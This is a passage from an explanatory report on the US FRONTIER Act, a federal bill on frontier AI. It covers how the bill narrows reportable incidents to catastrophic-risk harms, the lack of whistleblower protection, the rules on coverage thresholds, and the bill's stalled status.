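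The sponsors also narrowed the kinds of incident that would be reported to the federal regulator. The June draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which might have included a chatbot's failure to respond properly to a suicidal user. The FRONTIER Act replaces that category with harm from a catastrophic risk, though it does let members of the public report incidents.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, objects that an employee who reported an incident would have no protection against being fired. The June draft had included some protection.

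Only Congress could add a harm to the bill's list. The Under Secretary would have to reconsider the rules for company frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years, but neither review could extend that list. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, which would reduce the number of companies covered, but could not lower them.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the revision but objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a route for whistleblowers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Like the SELF DRIVE Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Democrats will then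 control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the new Congress could still adopt a federal standard.
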